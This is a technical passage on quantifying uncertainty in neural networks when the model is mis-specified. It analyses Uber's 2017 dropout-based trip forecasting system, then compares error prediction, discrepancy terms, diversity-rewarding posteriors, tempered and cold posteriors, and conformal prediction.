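The deep ensemble had the best score on the shifted groups for both networks, but that score was still more than twice its score on familiar mice. Variational inference was slightly worse than a single network on familiar mice but better on the shifted groups, so a test on familiar mice alone would have wrongly favoured the single network for the shifted groups. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, likewise calls calibration on familiar data a weak predictor of behaviour under shift. It also recommends comparing methods using the same amount of computation, since much of an ensemble's apparent advantage comes from extra training. Each ensemble in the sleep study contained ten networks.

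The study does not settle whether exact Bayesian averaging is dangerous. Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to the steps of ordinary training, came closest of the methods to sampling from the posterior, and it did better than a single network. But each run started from an ordinary solution and may not have moved far enough from it for the undetermined weights to spread out.

Four of the five shifted groups had between four and eight recordings, and several conditions changed at once. The people scoring the recordings also differed between groups, and there is no universal convention for scoring sleep in rodents. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from a change in how the signals relate to the labels, and averaging over networks trained on the original labels could not correct this.

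## The 2017 Uber forecasting system

Uber's forecasters routinely faced distribution shift, because demand for rides on New Year's Eve or during a big sporting event differs from demand in an ordinary week. The company's earlier neural network gave no measure of uncertainty, which led to many false alarms on holidays. In 2017 Zhu and Laptev designed a replacement to account for all three sources of uncertainty in their classification, including misspecification, by which they meant a shift in the test data.

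The Uber researchers also wanted a method that engineers could apply to already trained networks. They chose Monte Carlo dropout because it needs no new loss function or extra parameters.

### Encoder, decoder and prediction network

The system forecast how many trips would be completed in a city on a given day, using data from the previous 28 days. It used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a series step by step and carry forward a set of numbers, called the state, that summarises the steps so far.

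Training began with two LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compressed the 28 days into its final state, and the decoder used that state to predict the next few values of the series. The decoder can only do this well if the state preserves the series' informative features. Zhu and Laptev then removed the decoder and passed the encoder's state, along with external information such as holidays, to a prediction network with three ordinary layers, which they trained to forecast the next day.

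Zhu and Laptev used one model for all the cities. To remove differences in scale, they took logarithms of the trip counts and subtracted the first day's value from each 28-day window. When they plotted the encoder's states in two dimensions, weekdays and weekends formed separate clusters, with Fridays usually in between.

### The two algorithms

Let $g$ be the encoder, $h$ the prediction network and $x$ a new 28-day series. The first algorithm repeats these steps $B$ times:

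1. Run $g$ on $x$ with random units switched off. Within the LSTM layers, the same units stay off for the whole series.
2. Append the external information to the encoder's state.
3. Run $h$ on the result, again with random units switched off, and record the forecast $\hat y_b$.

The average of the $B$ forecasts is the prediction $\hat y$, and their variance is

$$\eta_1^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\hat y_b - \hat y)^2$$

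The second algorithm estimates the noise from $V$ validation cases, which played no part in fitting the weights. It runs the network on each case without dropout and averages the squared residuals:

$$\eta_2^2 = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\big(y'_v - h(g(x'_v))\big)^2$$

It then combines the two estimates into a total standard deviation and a 95 per cent prediction interval:

$$\eta = \sqrt{\eta_1^2 + \eta_2^2}, \qquad \hat y \pm 1.96\,\eta$$

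If $\eta_1$ is 0.06 and $\eta_2$ is 0.08 on the natural logarithmic scale, then $\eta$ is 0.10, and a forecast of 10,000 trips has an interval from about 8,200 to 12,200. The noise estimate $\eta_2$ is the same for every forecast, so only $\eta_1$ can widen the interval on an unusual day.

Zhu and Laptev switched off 5 per cent of the units in each layer. The random error in the estimated uncertainty falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the number of passes, and they found that a few hundred passes were enough.

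### Accuracy and coverage

Zhu and Laptev used four years of daily trip counts from eight large North American cities. They trained the system on the first three years, validated it on the next four months and tested it on the last eight months. The system's average percentage error was 5.9, compared with 9.2 for a plain LSTM of similar size and 13.5 for repeating the previous day's figure. The improvement over the plain LSTM may not be due entirely to the encoder, because Zhu and Laptev added the holiday information at the same time.

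The table shows the coverage of the nominal 95 per cent intervals in each city. The published percentages correspond to 263 test days per city, and the last column shows the number of misses this implies.

| City | Dropout in prediction network only | Dropout in encoder too | Noise added | Days missed by the full interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 78.3% | 91.3% | 94.3% | 15 |
| Boston | 85.9% | 95.8% | 99.2% | 2 |
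| Chicago | 71.9% | 80.2% | 90.5% | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 76.4% | 92.4% | 94.3% | 15 |
| New York City | 76.4% | 85.6% | 95.4% | 12 |
| San Francisco | 78.3% | 95.1% | 96.2% | 10 |
| Toronto | 80.2% | 90.9% | 94.7% | 14 |
| Washington D.C. | 78.3% | 93.5% | 97.0% | 8 |
| Average | 78.2% | 90.6% | 95.2% | 12.6 |

The average for the full method is almost exactly 95 per cent, but the results differ between cities. A correct interval would miss about 13 days in 263, and seldom fewer than 6 or more than 20 if misses on different days were independent. Boston's intervals were therefore too wide and Chicago's too narrow.

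Zhu and Laptev did not report coverage for holidays separately, although holidays were a main reason for building the system. Their test period included six US holidays, about 2 per cent of the days, so the intervals could have missed the true values on all six and still had 95 per cent coverage overall.

### What dropout in the encoder measures

Average coverage rose from 78 to 91 per cent, which Zhu and Laptev attributed to the encoder capturing "potential model misspecification". They reasoned that an unusual series would have an unusual representation, and that dropout in the encoder would make the spread of the forecasts reflect this.

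But the encoder's weights are as uncertain as any others. Applying dropout only to the prediction network treats them as exactly known, which leaves out part of the ordinary model uncertainty. Applying dropout to the encoder too would widen the intervals and raise coverage even if the model were correct and the test days came from the same population as the training days. The rise in coverage therefore doesn't measure mis-specification alone, and the method doesn't estimate mis-specification separately, because $\eta_1$ combines it with model uncertainty.

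Zhu and Laptev also described the encoder as a way to measure how far a new series lies from the training series, but neither algorithm calculates this distance. The decoder's errors might have revealed an unfamiliar series, though the decoder is not used in forecasting.

Dropout variance depends on how much the units contribute to the forecast. If a unit adds an amount $c$ and is dropped 5 per cent of the time, it contributes a variance of $0.05 \times 0.95 \times c^2$. This is 4.75 if $c$ is 10 and 0.19 if $c$ is 2. An unfamiliar series widens the interval only if it makes the units contribute more, and training does not ensure that it will.

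In Boston and San Francisco, dropout alone gave 95 per cent coverage before Zhu and Laptev added any noise. Since daily trips surely vary by chance, the dropout variance in these cities was probably too large to represent only uncertainty about the weights.

Zhu and Laptev did not report testing the system on deliberately altered series with and without dropout in the encoder, which could have shown whether the encoder responds to shift. The nearest evidence is that New Year's Eve had the highest estimated uncertainty of the six holidays, and in their experience it is usually the hardest day to predict. But three years of training data contain only three New Year's Eves per city, so ordinary model uncertainty should be high on that day too.

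### What the held-out residuals contain

In the original version of Monte Carlo dropout, the noise level follows from an assumption about the prior, so a poor assumption can make the intervals far too wide or too narrow. Estimating the noise from held-out residuals avoids this. However, the squared residuals include the squared bias and the training variance (how much the forecast varies from one training set to another) as well as the true noise. Zhu and Laptev left out the bias because they assumed that the network's forecasts were unbiased. According to Uber's blog post about the system, the noise estimate approaches the true noise with more data "if the model is unbiased".

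$\eta_1$ is also supposed to estimate training variance, so the total counts that variance twice. In the kiosk example, after ten days at 20 °C, a forecast for 30 °C had a noise variance of 100 and a model uncertainty of 22. Squared residuals on held-out 30 °C days would average 122, already the full expected squared error. Adding the model uncertainty again gives 144. The resulting interval is 9 per cent too wide and covers nearly 97 per cent of outcomes.

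Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2020), in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks*, credit Zhu and Laptev with improving on the original dropout method, but point out that such a noise estimate is consistent only if the noise variance is the same at every input. They simulated data with a noise variance of 1 and trained a small network with five hidden units on 1,200 cases. They added the dropout variance from 70 passes to the average squared residual on 300 test cases.

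| Share of units switched off | Average squared residual (true noise is 1) | Outcomes outside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.03 | 4% |
| 1% | 2.91 | 4% |
| 5% | 3.83 | 0% |
| 10% | 3.89 | 1% |
| 20% | 6.64 | 0% |

The residuals overstated the noise by a factor of about three or more, and the intervals were much too wide at the three higher dropout rates. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues recommend the dropout rate that gives the most accurate forecasts, which in this case also gave nearly correct coverage. Zhu and Laptev chose their rate in a similar way and found that the estimated uncertainty was stable over a reasonable range of rates. Their network had hundreds of units, so it was probably less sensitive to losing a few of them than a network with five would be.

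The Uber intervals covered 95.2 per cent of outcomes, which is surprisingly low if double counting makes intervals too wide. If forecast errors followed a bell curve and were as large in the validation months as in the test months, $\eta_2$ alone would have given 95 per cent coverage, and adding a dropout variance that gave 91 per cent by itself would have raised it to about 99 per cent. On this rough calculation, coverage of 95.2 per cent requires validation errors only a little over half as large as the test errors.

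One possible reason is that Zhu and Laptev chose the dropout rate on the validation set. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues warn that using the same data for tuning and for estimating noise makes the noise estimate too low. But tuning one setting seems unlikely to halve the errors, so the test months were probably also harder to forecast. In that case, the near-perfect average coverage came partly from two offsetting mistakes, and it might not recur in another period.

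### The anomaly test

Zhu and Laptev tested the intervals as a trigger for alerts by applying a network trained on a separate, larger dataset to 100 of Uber's service metrics, which people had labelled by hand. The system found all 17 true anomalies and raised four false alarms, a precision of 80.95 per cent.

Finding 17 out of 17 is a good result, but the sample is small, and the result is compatible with a true detection rate of about 84 per cent. Across all of Uber's metrics, precision improved by 4 per cent over the previous ad hoc method. Neither result shows whether the encoder's dropout helped, because Zhu and Laptev did not report the test without it.

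In anomaly detection, widening the prediction intervals when the input looks unusual prevents false alarms on holidays. But if a fault has already begun to distort the recent data, the wider intervals could hide it.

### The case for the design, and later use

The system's strongest advantage was that it needed little computation. Estimating the uncertainty took less than ten milliseconds per metric, which mattered to a company tracking millions of them. The method required no ensemble and no new loss function, and the residuals directly measured how wrong recent forecasts had been. The noise term includes some bias, but this matters little to a user who needs only the total width of an interval, provided that the bias stays about the same. Counting training variance twice widens the interval, which is a safer error than narrowing it.

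Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, examined the claim that dropout works on networks already trained without it. They found a difficulty: a low dropout rate produces too little spread, while a higher one quickly makes the forecasts worse. Their solution is to keep the rate low and multiply the dropout variance by a constant,

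$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{(y_n - \hat y_n)^2}{\hat\sigma_n^2}$$

where $\hat\sigma_n^2$ is the dropout variance for case $n$ of $N$ validation cases. With this correction, dropout added after training was competitive with dropout used throughout, on eight standard datasets and five crowd-counting tasks. So the claim of easy reuse holds, but only with rescaling. The constant also makes the dropout variance match the whole squared error, noise and bias included, so the rescaled figure no longer measures model uncertainty alone.

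Other researchers criticised the shape of the forecasts and the fixed dropout rate. *MOrdReD* (2018) objected that work applying dropout to time series tacitly assumed a single-peaked bell curve, and the Uber intervals make the same assumption. *AA-Forecast* (2022) valued dropout as a ready-made solution but argued that a fixed setting makes forecasts less robust to anomalies, the events Uber most wanted to handle.

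Without a good noise estimate, dropout can produce intervals that are far too narrow. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) reports that nominal 95 per cent intervals from Monte Carlo dropout contained only 19.3 per cent of outcomes. The paper's own method, which sets interval width from held-out errors, covered 96.4 per cent with intervals about 18 times as wide. The comparison did not include the full Uber system, whose residual term helps prevent such narrow intervals. The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) reports that researchers still use dropout to forecast traffic, wind power and rainfall, although it underestimates posterior uncertainty. Some now combine it with a network that also predicts the noise variance, so they don't have to assume constant noise.

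Within a year, Uber staff were presenting a simpler scheme. In the conference talk *Detecting time series anomalies at Uber scale with recurrent neural networks*, Pasqua and Chen (2018) divided prediction uncertainty into model uncertainty, estimated from 500 dropout passes, and inherent noise, estimated from residuals. Their slides cite the 2017 work but do not list mis-specification as a source of uncertainty.

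## Other ways to estimate or allow for mis-specification

A Bayesian neural network's posterior compares the networks in the model class only with one another, so it cannot show that all of them are wrong. Other methods use extra information, such as the distance between a new input and the training data, or the errors on held-out records. Some add a second, more flexible model, and some change how the networks are weighted. Conformal prediction makes the intervals wide enough to reach the intended coverage, without explaining the uncertainty.

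### Distance from the training data

Uber's encoder compressed each series into a summary that could have shown how unfamiliar the series was, but neither of Uber's algorithms measured this. Several other methods measure how unfamiliar a new input is by comparing its features (the numbers that a network's last hidden layer computes) with those of the training data.

A simple version fits a bell curve to the training features of each category. An input whose features have a low density under all the curves is unfamiliar. Another version replaces the network's output layer with a Gaussian process, a model that treats the outputs at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian, with a correlation that falls with distance. Suppose the correlation between two points a distance $d$ apart is $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where $\ell$ is a fixed length, and each output has variance $s^2$ before training. After one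 noise-free observation, the variance that remains at distance $d$ from it is

$$s^2\big(1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\big)$$

This is zero at the observed point, 63 per cent of $s^2$ at a distance of $\ell$, and almost all of $s^2$ at $3\ell$. It never exceeds $s^2$, however far the input is from that point.

Both versions fail if the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one. This happens easily because training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to preserve any other difference between inputs. Designers therefore usually limit how much each layer can stretch or shrink the distances between inputs.

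Malinin and Gales's prior networks are trained to indicate directly when an input is unfamiliar. The network outputs a distribution over the category probabilities instead of a single set of them. With two categories, it might output a distribution tightly concentrated around 50–50 for a familiar but ambiguous image, and a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 for an unfamiliar image. The forecast is 50–50 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases. But the mutual information between the outcome and the probabilities is 0.28 bits for the uniform distribution and only about 0.007 bits for a concentrated one (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 50). This mutual information measures "distributional uncertainty", which Malinin and Gales added as a separate type of uncertainty. The network is trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs, so it may not detect kinds of unfamiliar input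 that the examples leave out.

In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested two distance-aware output layers on a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, using pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. One of them, a Gaussian process layer called DUE, gave a house number a higher uncertainty than a familiar photograph 92.9 per cent of the time. It was less good at ranking the house numbers by the classifier's error, with a rank correlation of 0.378 between uncertainty and error, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A density estimate alone reached 0.305.

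Distance from the training data is a poor guide to error when the model is wrong. The straight line fitted to $x^2$ is 0.083 too high at $x = 0.5$, although training points surround that input, so no measure of distance would reveal this error. But the quadratic model was accurate to about 0.09 at $x = 2$, far outside its training range.

### Observed errors

Lahlou and colleagues' own method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), trains a second model to predict the errors of the first. In the simplest case, the user runs the trained main model on held-out records, computes the squared error for each, and fits a function $e(x)$ to these errors. DEUP then subtracts an estimate of the noise variance, $a(x)$:

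$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$$

If both estimates are right, $u(x)$ is the squared gap between the prediction and the true mean, whatever caused the gap. For the straight line at $x = 0$, held-out squared errors average 0.0378 and the true noise variance is 0.01. The difference, 0.0278, is the square of the line's bias, 0.167. The typical error implied by the line's posterior after 1,000 records was 0.008.

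$a(x)$ is difficult to estimate. The main network's variance output already includes the squared bias, so subtracting it would leave nothing. Lahlou and colleagues suggest estimating $a(x)$ from repeated measurements at the same input, as biologists do, or from an instrument's known margin of error. Where neither is possible, they set $a(x)$ to zero and treat the result as a cautious overestimate.

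The second model also needs to learn from errors made in conditions like those where the first will be used. When new measurements arrive one at a time, the current model can be tested on each one before that measurement is added to the training data, so no data need to be held back. For the image classifier, Lahlou and colleagues simulated unfamiliar inputs by repeatedly training on eight of the ten categories and recording the errors on the other two. They gave the second model an estimate of each image's density, the variance from DUE, and a marker for whether the image had been in the training data. Adding the image itself made the second model worse. On the house numbers, DEUP's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the actual errors, compared with 0.381 for a deep ensemble.

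They also predicted how strongly pairs of cancer drugs reinforce each other, using 1,385 pairs tested on one type of cancer cell. The table compares the uncertainty estimates on pairs held out for testing.

| Method | Correlation with size of error | Coverage of 68% intervals | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.14 | 11.4% | 3.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.30 | 10.8% | 3.4 |
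| DUE | 0.12 | 15.2% | 3.5 |
| DEUP | 0.47 | 36.1% | 13.1 |

DEUP did best, but its intervals still contained only about half as many outcomes as they should have. If the errors were normally distributed, DEUP's intervals would need to be about twice as wide to contain the right number, and the ensemble's about seven times as wide.

This comparison is weaker evidence about mis-specification than it seems. Lahlou and colleagues did not subtract noise in either test, so DEUP's intervals covered the whole error. The dropout and ensemble networks had not learned a noise variance, so their intervals covered only model uncertainty. Part of DEUP's advantage on the drug pairs may therefore come from including noise that the other two left out.

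Squared errors also vary a lot. If errors follow a bell curve, a single squared error has a standard deviation 1.4 times its average, so estimating the average to within 10 per cent takes about 200 held-out records with similar inputs. Where there are no outcomes, the error model has to extrapolate too. At $x = 2$, the straight line's squared bias is 4.7, over 100 times the largest average squared error in the training range.

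### A model of the discrepancy

Statisticians who fit computer simulations to measurements have long had to work with models they know to be wrong. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed giving the error a term of its own. Leaving out a scale factor, their model is

$$y = f(x; w) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $f$ is the simulation, $\delta$ is a smooth discrepancy function and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The usual choice for $\delta$ is a Gaussian process centred on zero. The data can separate $\delta$ from $\varepsilon$ because the discrepancy is similar at neighbouring inputs, whereas the noise varies independently from one record to the next.

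With enough records between 0 and 1, the discrepancy for the straight line would approach $x^2 - x + \tfrac{1}{6}$, and the forecasts in that range would be right. Adding $\delta$ in effect turns mis-specification into model uncertainty within a larger class of models, and more data can reduce that uncertainty.

However, the data determine only the sum of $f$ and $\delta$. Raising the slope of the line by 1 and subtracting $x$ from the discrepancy leaves every forecast unchanged, so only the priors can favour one slope over the other. This matters if the slope is a physical quantity that a scientist wants to estimate, or if anyone wants to extrapolate. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 that ignoring the discrepancy makes estimates biased and overconfident, and that adding a discrepancy term with a vague prior does not solve the problem, because the modeller needs realistic prior knowledge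 of how the simulation goes wrong.

The straight line shows what happens without such knowledge. If the line stays at $x - \tfrac{1}{6}$, the discrepancy can be given a prior variance of 0.0056, the average squared bias in the training range. Far from the data, the discrepancy returns to its prior, which has mean zero. The forecast at $x = 2$ is therefore 1.83, and adding the noise variance of 0.01 to the discrepancy variance gives a total of 0.0156. This equals the inflated noise variance learned with the plain line, so the interval is no wider than before, and the forecast is still wrong by 2.17.

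Liu, Kioumourtzoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate Uncertainty Estimation and Decomposition in Ensemble Learning*, apply the same idea to a weighted average of existing models, which could be neural networks. They used it to combine three models of air pollution in eastern Massachusetts. Their Bayesian nonparametric ensemble adds a Gaussian process $\delta(x)$ to the weighted average, then corrects the assumed noise with a second flexible function, $G$:

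$$F(y \mid x) = G\big[\Phi(y \mid x, \mu)\big], \qquad \mu = \sum_k \omega_k f_k(x) + \delta(x)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the probability, under a bell curve centred on $\mu$, that the outcome is at most $y$, and $F$ is the corrected probability. One of their examples is a skewed gamma distribution, whose outcomes are never negative. A bell curve with the same mean and variance would give negative outcomes a probability of 11 per cent. With enough data, $G$ can remove this error, but $\delta$ cannot because it only moves the curve.

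Liu and colleagues call uncertainty about the weights $\omega_k$ parametric and uncertainty about $\delta$ and $G$ structural. The posterior also provides a test for bias at each input. If the probability that $\delta(x)$ is positive is close to 0 or 1, there is strong evidence that the original ensemble is biased there, while a probability near 0.5 means that the data show no clear bias in either direction. The test shows where the ensemble is biased and in which direction, which most methods do not.

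Far from the data, both corrections fade, leaving the original ensemble's forecast. Liu and colleagues see this as an advantage, since experts built the original models for the problem, but it helps only if those models extrapolate better than the straight line does. Structural uncertainty grows far from the data, but only up to the limit that the prior sets. The method can also miss a discrepancy that changes very quickly from one input to the next, because it looks like noise. Computation time grows with the cube of the number of records, so ten times as many records take about a thousand times as long, unless the user splits the data and accepts a cruder answer.

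### Rewarding disagreement

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, leaves the model class alone and questions the posterior. Bayes' rule favours weights that predict well individually, but the user relies on the average of their forecasts. The two are related by Jensen's inequality:

$$-\ln \mathbb{E}_w[p(y \mid x, w)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_w[-\ln p(y \mid x, w)]$$

The left side is the loss of the averaged forecast, and the right side is the average loss of the separate forecasts. The Bayesian posterior minimises the right side on the training data, plus a penalty for departing from the prior. As data accumulate, the posterior normally concentrates on the best single member of the class. This is ideal if that member is correct, but when all the members are wrong, an average of several can predict better than the best one.

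Suppose it rains on 55 per cent of days, and the class contains only two models, one that always forecasts an 80 per cent chance of rain and one that always forecasts 20 per cent. The first has the lower expected loss, 0.847 nats against 0.986, so with enough data the posterior concentrates on that model. A mixture with 58 per cent on the first model and 42 per cent on the second would forecast 55 per cent, with a loss of 0.688 nats.

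Masegosa tightens the inequality by subtracting a diversity term, which rewards disagreement between the sampled networks. For a distribution $q$ over the weights, the new training objective is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{E}_q\big[-\ln p(y_n \mid x_n, w)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\mathrm{Var}_q\big(p(y_n \mid x_n, w)\big)}{2\max_w p(y_n \mid x_n, w)^2} \;+\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{N}$$

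Minimising this objective without the middle term gives the ordinary posterior. In the rain example with unlimited data, minimising the new objective puts about 75 per cent of the probability on the first model. The forecast becomes 65 per cent and its loss falls to 0.708, which achieves most of the possible improvement.

In Masegosa's simplest test, a straight-line model assumed a noise variance of 1 when the real noise was much larger. The average log-likelihood on test data, where higher is better, was −13.09 for the exact Bayesian posterior, −10.56 with the diversity term and −7.89 with a tighter version of it. The paper gives the true noise variance as 5, but these scores fit a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5). A model with the right noise would then have scored about −3.03, so the diversity term closed about a quarter of the gap between the exact posterior and that score,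 and the tighter version closed about half. The tighter version's score corresponds to a total predictive variance of about 2.

The new posterior produced this extra width by spreading out the line's intercept. This spread compensates for noise missing from the model, so it no longer measures uncertainty about the weights, and more data would not remove it. Someone who applied the usual variance split to these forecasts would report high model uncertainty and mistakenly recommend collecting more data.

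The diversity term can do harm when the model is right. In a test with a correct noise assumption, the variational versions scored −1.45 and −1.44, close to the ideal of −1.42, but the ensemble versions scored −2.51 and −2.56. On CIFAR-10 classification, the ensembles improved, but no variational version beat a single ordinary network, which Masegosa attributes to a poor prior or an overly simple approximation. The ensemble members all had the same starting weights and training batches, so only the diversity term could have made them differ.

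A related proposal comes from materials science, where fast approximate models replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations. The slow calculations have almost no noise, so with plenty of data nearly all of the approximation's error is mis-specification, and an ordinary posterior narrows to almost nothing. In 2024, Swinburne and Perez proposed making the posterior wide enough for its predictions to reach every training point. In a noise-free version of the straight-line example, the sampled lines would have to reach 0.167 above the best line at the ends of the range and 0.083 below it in the middle, however many records there were. With noisy data, the same rule would also widen the posterior to cover the noise.

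### Tempering the likelihood

A simpler change is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ before applying Bayes' rule:

$$p_\eta(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)^\eta\, p(w)$$

Raising the likelihood to the power $\eta = ½$ makes two records count as one. In an earlier example, the kiosk's owner assumed a daily scatter of 10 cones when it was really 20, so the 95 per cent credible interval for the weight contained the best value only 67 per cent of the time. Raising the owner's bell-curve likelihood, which has variance 100, to the power $\eta = ¼$ has the same effect on the weight's posterior as using the true variance of 400. The interval is then wide enough to contain the best value 95 per cent of the time.

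The owner would not know to choose ¼. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method, from 2017, goes through the records in order and measures how well the posterior from the earlier ones predicts the next. It selects the power between 0 and 1 that minimises

$$\sum_{n} \mathbb{E}_{p_\eta(w \mid D_{n-1})}\big[-\log p(y_n \mid x_n, w)\big]$$

where $D_{n-1}$ contains the first $n-1$ records. Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other ways of choosing the power. A method by Syring and Martin was the most reliable at giving credible intervals the right coverage. It resamples the data many times and adjusts $\eta$ until the intervals contain the best-fitting value as often as they should. In some of their examples, the model was too wrong for any of the four to repair.

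Even a perfect choice of $\eta$ corrects only the uncertainty about the best-in-class model, without moving that model closer to the truth. For the straight line with 1,000 records, raising the posterior standard deviation at $x = 0$ from 0.008 to the actual error of 0.167 would take a power of about 1/450, so the 1,000 records would count as about two. The same power would also widen the posterior at inputs where the line is right.

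SafeBayes and Masegosa's method have opposite aims. SafeBayes is meant to concentrate the posterior on the best single member of the class, and Masegosa regards this concentration as the reason for poor forecasts. In the rain example, SafeBayes would succeed if it settled on the 80 per cent forecast. The right aim depends on the use. A physicist estimating a meaningful parameter may prefer the best single setting, while a forecaster should prefer the mixture.

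### Are cold posteriors evidence of a wrong model?

SafeBayes makes the posterior wider. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks often predict better when the posterior is artificially narrower. They wrote the posterior with a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to a temperature of $T = 1$, and a "cold" posterior has $T$ below 1. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022) reports that a Bayes by Backprop classifier improved significantly at temperatures far below 1.

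If the likelihood, the prior and the posterior calculation are all correct, a temperature of 1 should be best. So if cooling improves the predictions, this suggests that at least one of the three is wrong, and researchers disagree about which.

A wrong likelihood could be responsible, as the kiosk example shows. If the owner assumes a scatter of 10 cones and the real scatter is 5, each record should get four times the weight, so the right temperature is ¼. Aitchison proposed a similar explanation for image classifiers. People who assemble image datasets tend to discard images whose labels are disputed, so the remaining labels are less noisy than the likelihood assumes. Other researchers blame priors that do not suit the network, or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

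Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, argues that mis-specification causes the effect only if the posterior underfits. The proof, which tempers only the likelihood, starts from the fact that cooling always improves the average fit to the training data. With $\lambda = 1/T$ and $G$ as the average over the posterior of $-\ln p(D \mid w)$,

$$\frac{dG}{d\lambda} = -\mathrm{Var}\big(\ln p(D \mid w)\big) \le 0$$

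If cooling improves the test loss as well, then another posterior is better on both training and test data, which is what Zhang means by underfitting. This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. One consequence is that a model can be badly wrong without any cold posterior effect. The kiosk with a real scatter of 20 cones is an example, because it needs a warmer posterior.

Pitas and Arbel (2022), in *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, question whether $T = 1$ should be treated as special when data are limited. They study bounds on the test error that contain a temperature, which need not be 1. On three regression datasets and one dataset of handwritten digits, such a bound closely followed the test loss as the temperature changed. The bound uses quantities that are unknown in practice, so it is more useful for explaining the cold posterior effect than for choosing a temperature.

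The strongest recent evidence points to the approximation as the source of the cold posterior effect. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on three image datasets with seven approximation methods and four families of prior, at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. They left out data augmentation so that it could not affect the results. The size of the effect depended heavily on the approximation method and little on the prior. It was pronounced for two forms of variational inference with independent bell curves, varied for the Laplace approximation, and weaker for methods that train several networks and push them apart.

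All seven methods used the same images and the same kind of likelihood, so mis-specification alone cannot explain why the effect differed between them. Cheng and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Odgers and colleagues, who showed in 2026 that independent bell curves can overestimate the variance of predictions. In the earlier example of two correlated weights, the closest independent bell curves gave the sum a variance of 0.38, when the true figure was 0.2. A temperature of about 0.53 would correct this, but it would also shrink the variance of the difference between the weights, which was already far too small. Cooling therefore improves forecasts that depend mainly on the sum, even when the model is exactly right.

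The likelihood and the prior could still contribute to the effect. Zhang points to experiments in which researchers removed or weakened it by changing only the likelihood or the prior. Approximation is therefore not the whole explanation, though the experiments do not show that the effect would persist under exact inference. Cheng and colleagues also tested only simple priors with fixed settings. But if a poor approximation can produce the effect in a correct model, and a wrong model may not produce it at all, then the best temperature is not a reliable test for mis-specification.

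### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues developed, produces intervals with a guaranteed coverage even if the model is wrong. In its simplest form, the user sets aside 99 records, trains the model on the others and sorts the 99 absolute errors by size. The 95th smallest error, $q$, becomes the half-width of the interval for a new case:

$$\hat y \pm q$$

The guarantee requires the new record to be exchangeable with the 99, which means that every ordering of the 100 records is equally probable. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95 per cent probability of being among the 95 smallest. With $n$ records and a target coverage of $1 - \alpha$, the half-width is the error with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The argument does not depend on the weights, the prior or the shape of the noise. Haußmann and colleagues contrast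 this guarantee with deep ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks, which depend more on empirical checks.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With a single calibration set of 99 records, the true coverage typically differs from 95 per cent by about 2 percentage points, and with 999 records by about 0.7.

The user can also divide each error by the model's standard deviation for that prediction before sorting, which makes the final interval wider where that standard deviation is larger. The deep ensemble's intervals for drug pairs contained 10.8 per cent of outcomes instead of 68, and this method would have widened them to contain about 68 per cent.

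Conformal prediction leaves the straight line's prediction interval almost unchanged, because it guarantees only average coverage, which was already right. The half-width that gives 95 per cent coverage on average between 0 and 1 is about 0.245, the same as before. The interval therefore still contains too few outcomes at the ends of the range and too many where the line crosses the curve.

If the test inputs move to the range from 1 to 2, the records are no longer exchangeable, and the same interval contains only about 8 per cent of outcomes. Weighting the calibration errors by the density ratio restores the guarantee for some covariate shifts, but it fails here, as importance weighting did, because no calibration record comes from the new range. Haußmann and colleagues note that most other methods are also calibrated only for new data from the training distribution.

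Conformal intervals also don't show why a prediction is uncertain. A half-width of 0.245 could come from noisy outcomes, too few records or a wrong curve. The intervals are enough for someone who needs only a reliable range, but deciding whether to collect more data or change the model also requires one of the other methods.

| Approach | What it detects or corrects | What it needs | What it misses |
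|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Features that preserve distance, or examples of unfamiliar inputs | A wrong model on familiar inputs |
| Prediction of errors (DEUP) | Excess error from any cause, including bias | Held-out outcomes and a separate estimate of the noise | Errors in conditions for which there are no outcomes |
| Discrepancy term | Smooth bias in the mean; in Liu and colleagues' version, also the wrong shape of noise | A realistic prior for the discrepancy, and a lot of computation | Bias far from the data, or bias that changes too quickly to tell from noise |
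| Diversity term | Forecasts that are too narrow because the posterior has settled on one wrong model | A changed training objective | The cause of the error; the ensemble version can also spoil a correct model |
| Tempered posterior | The wrong width of the posterior | A way to choose the power | The bias of the best-in-class model |
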